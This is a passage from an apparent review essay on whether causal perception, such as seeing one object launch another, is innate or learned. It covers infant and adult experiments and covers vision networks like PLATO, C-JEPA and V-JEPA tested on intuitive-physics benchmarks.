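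Better evidence for a special link between seeing causation and feeling force comes from an experiment that tested the link in the other direction, from seeing to feeling. In 2013, Wolff and Shepard showed people short films of causal and non-causal events and then applied a force to their hand. People noticed the force sooner after a causal event, but they were no quicker to notice a sound or a flash of light. White's theory predicts this result because seeing a push should call up the feeling of one, while an explanation based on coincidences does not predict it.

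Neither study fully tests the theory. The handle moved with the red train, so participants felt something like being pushed, but White treats the experience of pushing as more important. Chase and colleagues expect a force tied to either train to have the same effect in their model, while White would have reason to expect a stronger effect from a force tied to the blue train. All the participants were also adults, and a lifetime of seeing, hearing and feeling collisions together would link their senses whether the visual impression was learned or built in.

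### Infants who have handled little

If the action theory is right, causal perception should not develop before the experiences it depends on. According to Liu, infants begin to reach for and pick up objects at about four to five months and to manipulate them at about six to eight. They begin to group launches by causality at about six months. The timing fits the theory well, although many other abilities change in the same months.

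The newborns' preference for launches may have nothing to do with causality, but Liu's finding with three-month-olds is a more serious problem for the idea that infants learn causal perception by handling objects. The infants were already sensitive to contact between a reaching hand and an object, although they could not yet pick up or manipulate anything.

They did have some experience of making things happen, however. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) describe a long line of experiments in which infants of two to three months kick more often when their kicks move a mobile above the cot. So by three months an infant can learn that its own movement has an effect. But the infant does not touch the mobile, and the event looks nothing like a launch. If this experience teaches infants about causes, it must teach something more abstract than the patterns of contact that White's theory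 relies on. That would be closer to the view of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children discover causality through the effects of their own actions.

Researchers can also give infants the missing experience. *The case of CAUSE* points to studies with "sticky mittens", which let babies pick up toys before they can grasp and seem to help them learn what their actions do. In 2012, Rakison and Krogh used the mittens to test whether action helps infants under six months perceive causality, and their results suggested that it does. This is the theory's most direct support. But a baby in sticky mittens also sees toys move in new ways and probably pays closer attention to them. To show that feeling and acting matter, an experiment has to compare these babies with others who see the same movements and are equally interested in them.

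The theory is less able to explain the order in which abilities appear. Infants have far more experience of pushing and carrying than of clean collisions, so they should understand entraining first. Yet Bélanger and Desrochers found that six-month-olds noticed a reversal of roles in launching but not in entraining. White mentions this result without trying to explain it.

### Two categories from one kind of learning

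Any theory of how people learn causal perception must also explain why launching and entraining behave as separate categories in both adults' visual adaptation and infants' inferences.

Association could in principle produce the split between collisions and entraining, because the two events have different consequences and hands and people probably appear more often in entraining. But Benton's network could not learn the difference, because its input can represent only one moving thing at a time and entraining requires two. A richer input would remove this obstacle, but the theory would still have to explain why vision separates the two categories so sharply when both begin with one object moving up to another and touching it.

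A control experiment by Kominsky and Wenig counts against the idea that eye movements explain the split between launching and entraining. In entraining, the eye can keep following A, but in a launch it must switch from A to B. If this difference were the basis of the categories, adapting to a disc moving alone should have much the same effect as adapting to entraining, but in the experiment it did not.

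The action theory gives the most natural account, because a blow feels like a brief shock and a push feels like a force that lasts as long as the contact. White uses the duration of contact to explain why some displays look like pushing and others like pulling. The theory would also explain why the ten-month-olds treated a puppet carried by a hand as moved by something else, but a launched puppet as if it had moved by itself, since the infants had carried many things and launched few.

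Touch less obviously explains where adults draw the boundary between launches and pushes. In Kominsky and Wenig's experiments, people tended to report a launch until A had stayed with B for about 63% of B's movement. A hand that stays with an object for half its movement would ordinarily count as pushing it, although these events were so short that the comparison may be unfair. Like Rips's theory, the action theory has trouble explaining why adaptation depends on retinal location. If White replied that only the visual patterns adapt, and not the memories they are matched to, then something other than felt force would have to separate launches from pushes before the matching begins.

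Researchers could use sticky mittens to test whether felt force creates the two categories. One group of young infants could practise knocking toys away, and another pushing them along. If felt force does create the categories, each kind of practice should mainly improve infants' understanding of the matching display.

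## What can be built into a vision system

Every theory of how people learn causal perception assumes that something is built in. Benton's network, for example, starts with a scene already divided into two things, and Schlesinger and Barto's starts with a reward for keeping a block in view. Nativists assume more, but they rarely say exactly how much. In a vision system, the built-in part is whatever the designers fix in advance rather than leave to the training data. It may be a working detector of launches or little more than an instruction to predict what comes next.

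### A finished detector

At most, designers could build in a detector that responds to launches before the system has seen any. In *Neural theory for the perception of causal actions*, Fleischer, Christensen and colleagues (2012) describe a model that comes close to having such a detector. It uses units modelled on cells in the monkey brain, and they developed it to recognise a hand grasping or pushing a ball in ordinary video.

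| Stage | What it responds to | Where its settings come from |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Edges of different angles and sizes | Design |
| Fragments | Parts of hands and objects | Training without labels, by grouping similar patches of video |
| Whole shapes | The ball and particular hand postures | Training with labels |
| Hand movements | Hand postures in the right order | Designed links between the trained shape detectors |
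| Relative position | Where the hand is relative to the ball | A designed map, with the positions that suit each action learned from examples |
| Relative motion | Hand and ball approaching, separating or moving together | Design |
| Phases of an action | For example, the ball moving away from a hand that has stopped | Training with labels |
| Whole actions | Grasping or pushing | Design (it adds up the phases) |

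The researchers then replaced the hand and ball with a green disc and a blue disc that followed the same paths, which made the push closely resemble a launch. Without training the model on discs, they lowered the thresholds of its shape detectors so that these responded to any shape, and made the units for the phases of an action less selective. They also added a rule that treated the left disc as the hand when the discs were close together.

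Eighteen people rated how strongly the green disc seemed to make the blue one move. For pushes, the model's activity closely followed the ratings when the researchers added a pause at contact (a correlation of 0.94) or delayed only the blue disc's movement (0.99). The match was weaker for a gap between the discs (0.71). Each correlation compares only five or six versions of a display, so the weaker match could have been due to chance. The researchers had also adjusted some of the model's settings to fit the ratings.

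For both people and the model, a pause at contact lowered ratings for pushing but hardly affected those for grasping, presumably because people often hold an object for a moment before they lift it. In the model, a still hand on a still ball matches one of the learned phases of grasping but none of those of pushing.

So even this detector is partly learned. Its designers built in units that detect approach and separation, which capture much of what defines a launch, but it learned through training which combinations make up a push. Fleischer and colleagues conclude that fairly simple learning can produce some of the effects found in causal perception given the right architecture, which they think is probably largely innate. Because the model was trained on visual input of hands, with no touch input, it offers a purely visual alternative to White's theory that a launch calls up the feeling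 of a push.

An engineer could easily turn the model into an entirely built-in detector by copying its trained weights into a new system, which would then respond to launches without any training of its own. The copy would behave exactly like the original, so nobody could tell from their responses which of the two had learned.

### A starting bias

Designers can also build in a much simpler bias that directs the system's attention to what is worth learning. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman used this approach in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012) to teach a program to recognise hands. Infants learn to recognise hands in their first months, but the task was hard for computers at the time because hands take many shapes and rarely stand out in a scene.

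The program starts by looking for "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image makes a still part move or change after contact. It divides each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and reports a mover event when the following happens in a cell:

1. The cell looks stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell, and motion leaves it within one second.
3. The cell looks stable again for at least two seconds.
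4. Its appearance differs from what it was at the start.

Suppose a cell shows part of a cup on a table. If a hand enters, picks up the cup and carries it away, the cell then shows only the table, and the program reports a mover event. If the hand waves past the cup, the cell looks the same afterwards and the program reports nothing. The program can do this without recognizing hands or cups, or even detecting where one object ends and another begins.

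The program assumes that whatever caused the event was a hand. It cuts out a patch of the image around the cell, follows the moving region for two seconds and uses the resulting patches as examples of hands. About 65% of them show hands. A standard classifier trained on 2,500 of these patches and 2,500 from nearby regions found only 2% of the hands in the test videos, but 97% of its identifications were correct.

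The program had mostly learned to recognise hands in the act of grasping, so it then broadened its examples by tracking those hands as they changed posture and by learning where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. This let it learn new postures from hands in familiar places, and new places from hands in familiar postures. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

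The program also used mover events to learn to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so when a mover event began, the program found the person's face with a ready-made face detector and recorded the direction from the face to the event as the direction of gaze. To judge the gaze of a new face, it averaged the directions recorded for the ten most similar faces. With people it had not seen before, it was almost as accurate as two human observers.

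To find out how much the bias contributed, Ullman and colleagues replaced it with other ways of choosing the first 2,500 patches.

| How the program chose patches | Patches that showed hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any strong movement | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

The last three methods gave too few hands to train a useful detector. Movement in general worked better, but when both detectors were set to find 2% of hands, only 27% of the movement-trained detector's detections were hands, compared with 91% for the detector trained on mover events. A detector trained on footage of a person's own hands, filmed from near the head, was never more than 5% accurate on other people's hands as they handled objects. This doesn't count against White's theory, because the program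 received images of the hands but no bodily sensations from them.

The videos, about 65 minutes in total, suited the method because many showed actors handling objects at a table, so most of the things that moved other things were hands. The proportion might be lower in a home with pets, doors and rolling toys. The program also had other built-in help, including the face detector and the assumption that a tracked object moves continuously. But the comparison used the same classifier for every cue, so this help can't explain why mover events worked so much better.

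The program uses a crude form of causal detection to learn about hands, so it doesn't show that causal detection itself can be learned. But it suggests an answer to White's doubts about why evolution would have produced an innate version. A mover detector could have evolved because it helped infants find hands, and launches could set it off as a side effect.

An infant with such a detector would still have much to learn. By the program's rules, a launch should count as a mover event even with a half-second pause or a gap narrower than a cell. The rules also treat knocking a cup away (launching) and carrying it off (entraining) alike, although adults and infants distinguish the two.

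The title calls the bias innate, but the text describes it as "innate or early-learned" and leaves open whether infants acquire it from something simpler. Researchers disagree similarly about how infants recognise the movement of living things. *I like the way you move* describes one view that infants are born with specialised mechanisms for this, and another that they are born with more general preferences for certain kinds of motion, which learning builds on.

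### Objects supplied in advance

A system can start with a scene divided into objects without having any built-in sensitivity to causes. In 2022 DeepMind tested how much this division helps, using a network called PLATO. The network trained on computer-generated videos with masks that showed which pixels in each frame belonged to which object and identified the same object from one frame to the next.

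PLATO represents each object as a list of 16 numbers and has room for eight objects. A second part of the network then computes how each object might affect every other and predicts the lists for the next frame. This design builds in the assumption that objects can interact, but the network has to learn what happens when they do.

For comparison, DeepMind built two "flat" versions that described the whole scene with one list of numbers. One version's list had 16 numbers. The other's had 128, as many as PLATO used for all its objects together, which gave its predictor about four million more adjustable weights than PLATO's.

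The tests were adapted from experiments on infants. In one, a ball rolls behind the first of two pillars and comes out from behind the second without appearing between them. DeepMind made the impossible videos by splicing together parts of possible ones, so that they could not be identified from any single frame or pair of neighbouring frames. A network passed if its total prediction error was larger for the impossible videos. PLATO did well on all five physical principles tested, and video equivalent to 28 hours of visual experience was enough for it to show the effect. The larger flat network beat chance on only two of the five.

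Susan Hespos, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that it showed learning from experience goes far, but "only so far". That was a reasonable reading in 2022, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of having separate objects. The masks also gave PLATO each object's correct location and identity, which the flat versions lacked. And V-JEPA, a later network that doesn't receive scenes divided into objects, has done well on similar tests. PLATO therefore shows that object structure can make physics easier to learn, but not that a network needs it. None of the five principles directly concerned whether one object makes another move.

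### Making a network learn from interactions

A network that represents a scene as separate objects won't necessarily learn how they affect each other. It can often predict well by continuing each object's current motion, because collisions are brief and infrequent. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by changing what the network has to predict.

C-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. JEPAs predict codes rather than pixels. A code is a list of numbers that another network has produced to summarise part of the scene, and in C-JEPA each code describes one object. During training, the program gives the network an object's starting position, then hides the object's codes for the rest of the clip. The network must infer what happened to the object from the other objects. If a visible ball hits the hidden one, for example, the visible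 ball's sudden stop is a good clue to what happened to the hidden ball.

The researchers tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. A separate program learned to answer the questions from C-JEPA's predictions. On questions about what would have happened without one of the objects, it got 47.7% right when the same network was trained without hiding objects, and 68.8% when training hid four of the seven object codes.

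The gain depended heavily on how well the system identified objects. With a different object encoder, hiding two codes raised the score from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. In a task where an agent pushes a block into position, hiding one object at a time raised the success rate from 76.0% to 88.7%.

It isn't obvious whether C-JEPA's division into objects counts as built in. No one supplies masks marking the objects. The encoder learned to separate them in earlier training without labels, and its weights stay fixed while the predictor learns. Object structure is therefore built into the predictor, but the system as a whole learned it. An infant's causal perception might similarly start from a division into objects that the infant learned a few months earlier.

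The training target pushes the network to use interactions, but it doesn't specify which object is the cause. A ball's path before a collision can help predict what it hits, and the struck ball's later path can equally help reconstruct the first ball's approach. Nam and colleagues accept that what the network learns has no direction, unlike people's causal impressions. By "causal", they mean only that the past predicts the future in ways that still hold when objects are hidden, and they don't claim the network identifies true causes.

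Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, object that hiding an object changes what the network sees but not what happens. They instead run a simulator twice from the same state, once with an action and once without it, and train the network to predict the difference. In one artificial system, a network had to trace each action to one of four objects or three irrelevant variables. It chose an irrelevant variable every time. When the training also included which object changed first, it chose correctly in 99.95% of cases. Paired runs like these provide powerful evidence, but infants cannot watch the same moment twice. At best, they can push a toy on some occasions and leave it alone on others.

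### A generic learner

The least that designers can supply is a general-purpose architecture and a target for prediction. For a JEPA that predicts the next frame, the basic target is to minimise the average of

‖ẑ − z‖²

where z is the code of the frame that actually comes next and ẑ is the network's prediction of it. The double bars with the square mean that the program takes the difference between each pair of numbers, squares it and adds up the results. Nothing in this formula refers to objects, contact or causes.

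Designers of vision networks assume a good deal about the world. When they make a network start by processing small patches of an image, they assume that nearby points are more closely related than distant ones. Some also make the network apply the same filters everywhere, assuming that an edge looks much the same on the left as on the right.

Other assumptions concern time. V-JEPA's training hides blocks that cover part of the picture over several frames, and a network can fill these in only if things persist and change in an orderly way. If the frames of every video were randomly shuffled, the network would have almost nothing to learn about motion. Using the same weights for every clip also assumes that what happens in one clip helps predict what happens in others.

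A network trained to predict the codes of frames could make perfect predictions by giving every frame the same code, but it would learn nothing. To prevent this, designers add safeguards, such as having a slowly changing copy of the encoder produce the codes to be predicted. This amounts to assuming that different scenes should usually have different codes.

These assumptions are as useful for predicting clouds as collisions, so a network that started with only them and came to treat launches as special would have learned to do so. But the prediction target doesn't favour causes over coincidences. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that a network can learn that two events tend to occur together without learning what would happen if someone intervened. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a network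 has found the underlying causes either.

This is a serious problem for a robot that has to choose actions, but a smaller one for causal perception, which occurs even when the shapes on the screen don't push each other. To respond as people do, a network needs to detect the pattern of contact and timing that produces the impression of causation, and this pattern is visible in the video.

A harder test would make something other than contact the better predictor of the second disc's movement, as Schlottmann and Shanks did with a colour change. A network trained only on those displays should come to rely on the colour change. People still responded to the launch. To do the same, a network would need to have already learned a strong expectation about contact from other videos.

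### Which kind of structure each side needs

According to *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, nativists and empiricists agree that learning needs some innate structure but disagree about what kind. Empiricists want as little of it as possible, preferably a few mechanisms that work on any subject matter. A generic learner fits this description well. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner argues that the achievements of deep neural networks support a moderate form of empiricism.

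People who think causal perception is learned don't have to go that far, however. Cohen's and Benton's theories are about how infants come to see causes, and both could be right even if infants are born able to divide a scene into objects. But both theories are incompatible with an innate component that already responds to launches as causal.

Michotte's strong thesis requires a finished launch detector to be built in, and this detector must also be the source of people's other ideas about causes. Core-knowledge theories require innate object structure and some expectations about how objects behave, such as that one must touch another to move it. They don't require a launch detector, and are compatible with infants learning to see launches by applying these expectations to what they watch.

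A mover detector is harder to classify. If it is innate, nativists and empiricists might agree completely about what it does and still disagree about whether causal perception is innate. A nativist can say that infants are born sensitive to one thing moving another, which is roughly the weak form of Michotte's thesis. An empiricist can reply that the detector's four rules refer only to motion and change, and that infants learn later to see the events as causal.

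Asking what a vision system can still do when its designers remove a particular component is more useful than debating definitions of innateness, which won't settle what must be built in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether any general account of innateness is satisfactory. Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, complains that some people stretch "learning" to cover whatever evolution has produced, so that nothing could count as innate.

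*In Defense of Nativism*, by Margolis and Laurence, argues that neither nativists nor empiricists deserve the benefit of the doubt at the outset, and experiments with networks can be interpreted the same way. A system that started with objects but no launch detector, and learned to respond to launches as people do, would challenge Michotte but not core-knowledge theorists, who expect infants to start with objects. To challenge them as well, a network would have to succeed without being given objects, masks or mover events.

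## What networks learn about physics from watching video

V-JEPA, which Meta released in 2024, is the best-studied example of what a generic learner can learn about physics from video. Researchers have tested it on many of the events that psychologists show to infants.

### Filling in codes instead of pixels

V-JEPA trains on clips of 16 frames that last about three seconds. Each clip goes through five steps:

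1. The training program blanks out large blocks of the picture, in the same places in every frame.
2. An encoder turns the visible parts into codes.
3. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, turns the whole clip into codes.
4. A predictor uses the first encoder's codes to predict the second encoder's codes for the hidden blocks.
5. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

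The advantage of codes is clearest in a busy scene. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) gives the example of a suburban street, where a network that predicts pixels may focus on moving leaves and miss the colour of a traffic light. During training, V-JEPA's encoder tends to learn codes that leave out details the predictor can't work out, because those details only add to the error.

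The original training set contained about two million videos, including short clips of activities such as kayaking, clips of people handling things, and 15 years' worth of online tutorials.

### The surprise score

To test a trained network, researchers freeze its weights, show it the first few frames of a video and have it predict the codes of the frames that follow. The surprise score at that moment is

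S = ‖ẑ − z‖₁

where ẑ and z are again the predicted and actual codes. The small 1 means that the program adds up the sizes of the differences instead of their squares. It repeats this at regular intervals through the video, then takes either the average score or the highest.

Suppose a ball rolls into the picture and goes behind a screen. In the possible video it comes out on the other side, and in the impossible one it never does. The numbers here are invented, and real codes are far longer. Just before the ball should reappear, the network predicts the code (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The ball's reappearance has the code (0.7, 0.3, 0.6), which gives a score of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The empty scene has the code (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8.

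| Moment (invented scores) | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| The ball enters the picture | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The ball goes behind the screen | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The ball should reappear | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The network passes because the impossible video has the higher average score. But the ball's entrance also raised the score, although nothing impossible happened. Nobody could have predicted the entrance from an empty scene. V-JEPA cannot represent that a prediction is uncertain, as the neuroscientist Karl Friston pointed out to Quanta Magazine. Comparing two videos that are identical up to the crucial moment cancels out such effects.

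The real differences are much smaller than in this example. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones on one test set. The difference was consistent within matched pairs, but ordinary differences between scenes could easily hide it.

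### What V-JEPA got right and wrong

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of paired videos. IntPhys consists of simple computer-generated scenes in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump. GRASP is also computer-generated and covers more principles, including gravity and collisions. InfLevel-lab contains films of real objects. Guessing would give 50% on each set. The largest V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

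To compare physical properties, the researchers trained five smaller copies on the tutorials alone and tested them alongside 20 untrained networks with random weights. The untrained networks provide a baseline, because some pairs differ in superficial ways that even a network with random weights can detect.

| Property | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't appear or vanish | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
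| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't appear or vanish | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects don't change their motion spontaneously | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
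| Objects don't appear or vanish | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did not reliably beat the untrained networks on collisions, the closest of these tests to launching. In the impossible collision, a moving object hits a similar one, which stays still. V-JEPA also showed no reliable gain in either GRASP or InfLevel-lab on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. It failed on colour in GRASP and on gravity in InfLevel-lab as well.

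V-JEPA's short memory explains some of these failures. In InfLevel-lab, the tests of gravity and solidity depend on an introductory film that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can't retain that information long enough to use it. Memory doesn't explain the results for collisions and solidity in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be rare in the training videos, or that a network may need to act on objects to learn about them. They also attribute the results partly to the low frame rate, since V-JEPA received only one frame every 200 ms and the moment of contact could easily fall between frames. But almost any frame rate should be enough to show that a struck object never moves.

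On the same tests, VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. So did two language-based models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked which video in each pair was impossible. Both language-based models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models. VideoMAEv2 also trained on different videos from the network it was compared with, which confounds that comparison.

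On a larger, private set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA chose wrongly in fewer than 0.3% of pairs for each property, while people recruited online chose wrongly in 12.5% to 30%. The gap was smaller when they had to judge each video alone, with error rates of 19% to 30% for V-JEPA and 24% to 38% for people.

### How much video it needed

V-JEPA needed surprisingly little variety in its training videos. When Garrido and colleagues cut the tutorials from 15 years to 128 hours, it still chose correctly in over 70% of IntPhys pairs for every property. But they kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. A small version with 115 million weights, trained on all the tutorials, scored above 85%.

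The kind of video mattered more. A network trained only on clips of people handling objects, such as throwing or uncovering something, performed almost at chance, even though these clips show one object moving another far more reliably than a cookery lesson does. The set's small size probably doesn't explain this result, since its about 200,000 clips would total more than 128 hours even at three seconds each.

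Which parts of the video were hidden mattered less. Hiding random patches lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points. Hiding the end of each clip as well, which is closer to predicting the future, did not help.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist who spoke to Quanta Magazine, was impressed that the network showed such knowledge to be "learnable in the first place". Their conclusion is fair for the persistence of objects in simple scenes, provided the surprise score measures physical expectations.

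### Physics or familiar motion

A network might give a high surprise score to an object that jumps across the screen because the jump breaks the laws of physics, or just because such movement is rare in ordinary video. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by flipping videos or playing them backwards. This keeps many of the basic statistics of motion but can make the physics impossible.

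| Change to the video | Is the physics still possible? | Surprise on GRASP | Surprise on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped left to right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flipped upside down | Not if gravity matters | Yes | No |
| Played backwards | Not if gravity or momentum matters | Yes | No |

V-JEPA's results on GRASP were what one would expect from a network that had learned about gravity and inertia, but its results on IntPhys, where it had scored 98%, were the opposite of what one would expect.

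Neither explanation fits both sets. The GRASP result could still come from familiarity, because filmed objects fall more often than they rise, and turning a video upside down reverses that. The IntPhys result is odd even if V-JEPA learned only common movements, because Garrido and colleagues' training program randomly flipped clips left to right, so a mirror image should have been as familiar as the original. Something else in the IntPhys videos may be affecting the score.

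Other evidence suggests that these networks are sensitive to the direction of time. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry* compared prediction errors for 380 physics simulations played forwards and backwards. For V-JEPA 2, a newer version, the difference was largest when objects visibly lost energy throughout the video, and close to zero when the process was reversible. A video of a bouncing ball looks wrong in reverse if the ball bounces lower each time, but looks the same if the ball loses no energy.

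A more damaging result came from *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), which measured the prediction error of a large V-JEPA 2 on 256 versions of a scene with a falling ball. The ball had either a solid platform or an opening beneath it, and it either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
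|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not it had anything to land on. With a single cut-off for calling an event impossible, the model was right 81% of the time over the opening but 27% over the platform. An experimenter who tested only the opening would have concluded that it understood support. The model may have predicted that the ball would keep falling in both cases, or a ball that stayed at platform height may have been harder to predict.

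Changes in appearance unrelated to physics also affected the score. In another set of videos, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, while repeating a single frame usually raised it. A frozen picture should be very easy to predict, so these results suggest that the score partly measures how much a clip resembles the training videos.

The location of the error also matters. If a ball vanishes on the left but the extra error comes from a shadow on the right, the network has passed the test for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation occurred and calculated the score only there. They compared this local score with the usual one on 150 pairs of test videos made for PLATO, using a small V-JEPA early in its training on infants' head-camera footage. The two scores led to different results on 43 pairs. In 19,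 only the usual score was right, so the network's success did not come from the violation. In the other 24, only the local score was right, because errors elsewhere had hidden a correct response.

Agreement later rose to about 89% as training continued, so these figures may exaggerate the problem for finished networks. For a much larger V-JEPA, measuring errors only at the violation raised accuracy on continuous movement from about 68% to 73%, so the usual score can understate a network's ability as well as overstate it.

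### Newer networks and harder videos

V-JEPA's near-perfect score on IntPhys left little room for improvement, so Meta built a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos with moving cameras, shadows and cluttered backgrounds. Each scene has four versions. In one, a silver ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and changes course. In another, there is no brick and the ball rolls straight on. The remaining two swap these outcomes, so that the ball passes through the brick or changes course when no brick is there. This prevents a network from passing just because one path is more common than another.

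*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the newer network, which was trained on more than a million hours of video. The network was right 57.5% of the time on the main part of IntPhys 2, compared with 53.8% for the original V-JEPA and 96.4% for people. On solidity, it scored 46% with a fixed camera and 59% with a moving one. These groups of videos are small, and Bordes and colleagues reported each network's best result from several settings, so even the scores above 50% may partly reflect luck. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reported a score of 52% for V-JEPA 2 on the same test.

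Short memory is probably part of the problem. The videos last about ten seconds and often hide an object for much of that time, but V-JEPA 2 can handle only a few seconds at once, a memory that Garrido described to Quanta Magazine as "reminiscent of a goldfish". Moving viewpoints can't fully explain the poor performance, because Bordes and colleagues found that it was near chance even with a fixed camera.

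More training video hasn't led to steady progress on the older tests either. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) gives GRASP scores of 67% and 73% for two sizes of the original V-JEPA, but 53% and 65% for V-JEPA 2 networks of the same sizes. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP when every test used two frames of context. Garrido and colleagues chose the best number of frames for each property, but they found that using two throughout made only a small difference, so the gap must have other causes as well, such as the network version or how the researchers calculated the error.

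A newer JEPA, described in *LeWorldModel* (2026), has also passed a version of the infant test by giving higher surprise scores when an object teleports. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of violation ambiguous, because sudden jumps are also unusual movements.

### Reading physics from inside the network

A network may contain information that doesn't show up in its prediction errors. To look for it, researchers freeze the network and train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the activity of each internal unit by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe can learn to tell possible videos from impossible ones, the network must contain the information it needs in a fairly simple form. Unlike the surprise score, this method requires labelled examples of impossible events.

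Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys. In the early layers, the probes did little better than chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output. Probes could first detect objects' direction of motion at the same stage, but could detect speed from the start.

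Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represents direction and physical possibility along almost completely separate dimensions, although both depend on some of the same processing. The model therefore doesn't seem to work like the physics engine in a video game, which would use an object's direction to work out whether its next movement was possible.

Networks that generate video contain similar information. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from videos, and it creates a new video by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) ran this process backwards, gradually turning real test videos into noise, and probed the network along the way. It compared three diffusion models with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE on IntPhys and InfLevel. The probe judged one video at a time.

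The best diffusion model, WAN, averaged 81.3%, while a version of V-JEPA 2 averaged 71.4%. Probes trained on the compressed video that enters the diffusion models scored 50%, so the useful information emerged inside the networks. Other probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity nearly as well. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did about equally well on these measurements.

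The comparison probably understates how much V-JEPA 2 has learned about physics, because the headline figures average over all the layers. Joseph and colleagues' results suggest that the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers would lower its average. On IntPhys 2, every network that Esmati and colleagues tested scored between about 55% and 68%, and the diffusion networks had no clear advantage.

The ranking also depends on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used linear probes and more powerful probes that can follow changes over time. They counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by chance.

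| Network | Linear probe | More powerful probe |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% | 65% |
| VideoMAE | 31% | 74% |
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 50% | 48% |

The test has only 51 scenes, so the smaller differences mean little. But VideoMAE's 74% shows that a network trained to predict pixels can contain a good deal of information about what is physically possible. The low surprise scores that Garrido and colleagues found for its successor may therefore be due more to how they tested it than to what it had learned.

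A network also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe finds. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the diffusion models generated videos. The layers where noise most affected the probe's scores for how possible the videos were were mostly early ones, although probes worked best on the middle layers. Generated videos can also look realistic while breaking the laws of physics. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) found that the physical understanding of several earlier video generators, including Sora, was "severely limited" and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

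### From lasting objects to causes

V-JEPA's clearest successes concern what happens to a single object. A network can detect that a ball has vanished, changed shape or jumped by extrapolating from the ball's own past, without relating the ball to anything else.

Solidity and support each involve two objects, but one is usually a stationary wall or platform. A network could learn that balls don't go where walls are without representing the wall as what stops the ball. The falling-ball experiment suggests that V-JEPA 2's prediction errors may not reliably reflect even this regularity.

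In a launch, object B's movement depends on object A's arrival. A network could learn that objects persist and stay solid without learning that one object can move another. B's departure would then be as unpredictable to it as a ball entering the picture. The collision results in GRASP are consistent with this possibility, though failure on one test can't establish it.

Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a network represents the two movements separately. *I Act Therefore I Am* describes a mathematical result showing that a simplified JEPA can recover the hidden variables behind its input, but only up to a rotation. A single number in its code might therefore mix A's speed with B's position. Such a code is good enough for prediction, but no part of it has to represent A's movement separately from B's.

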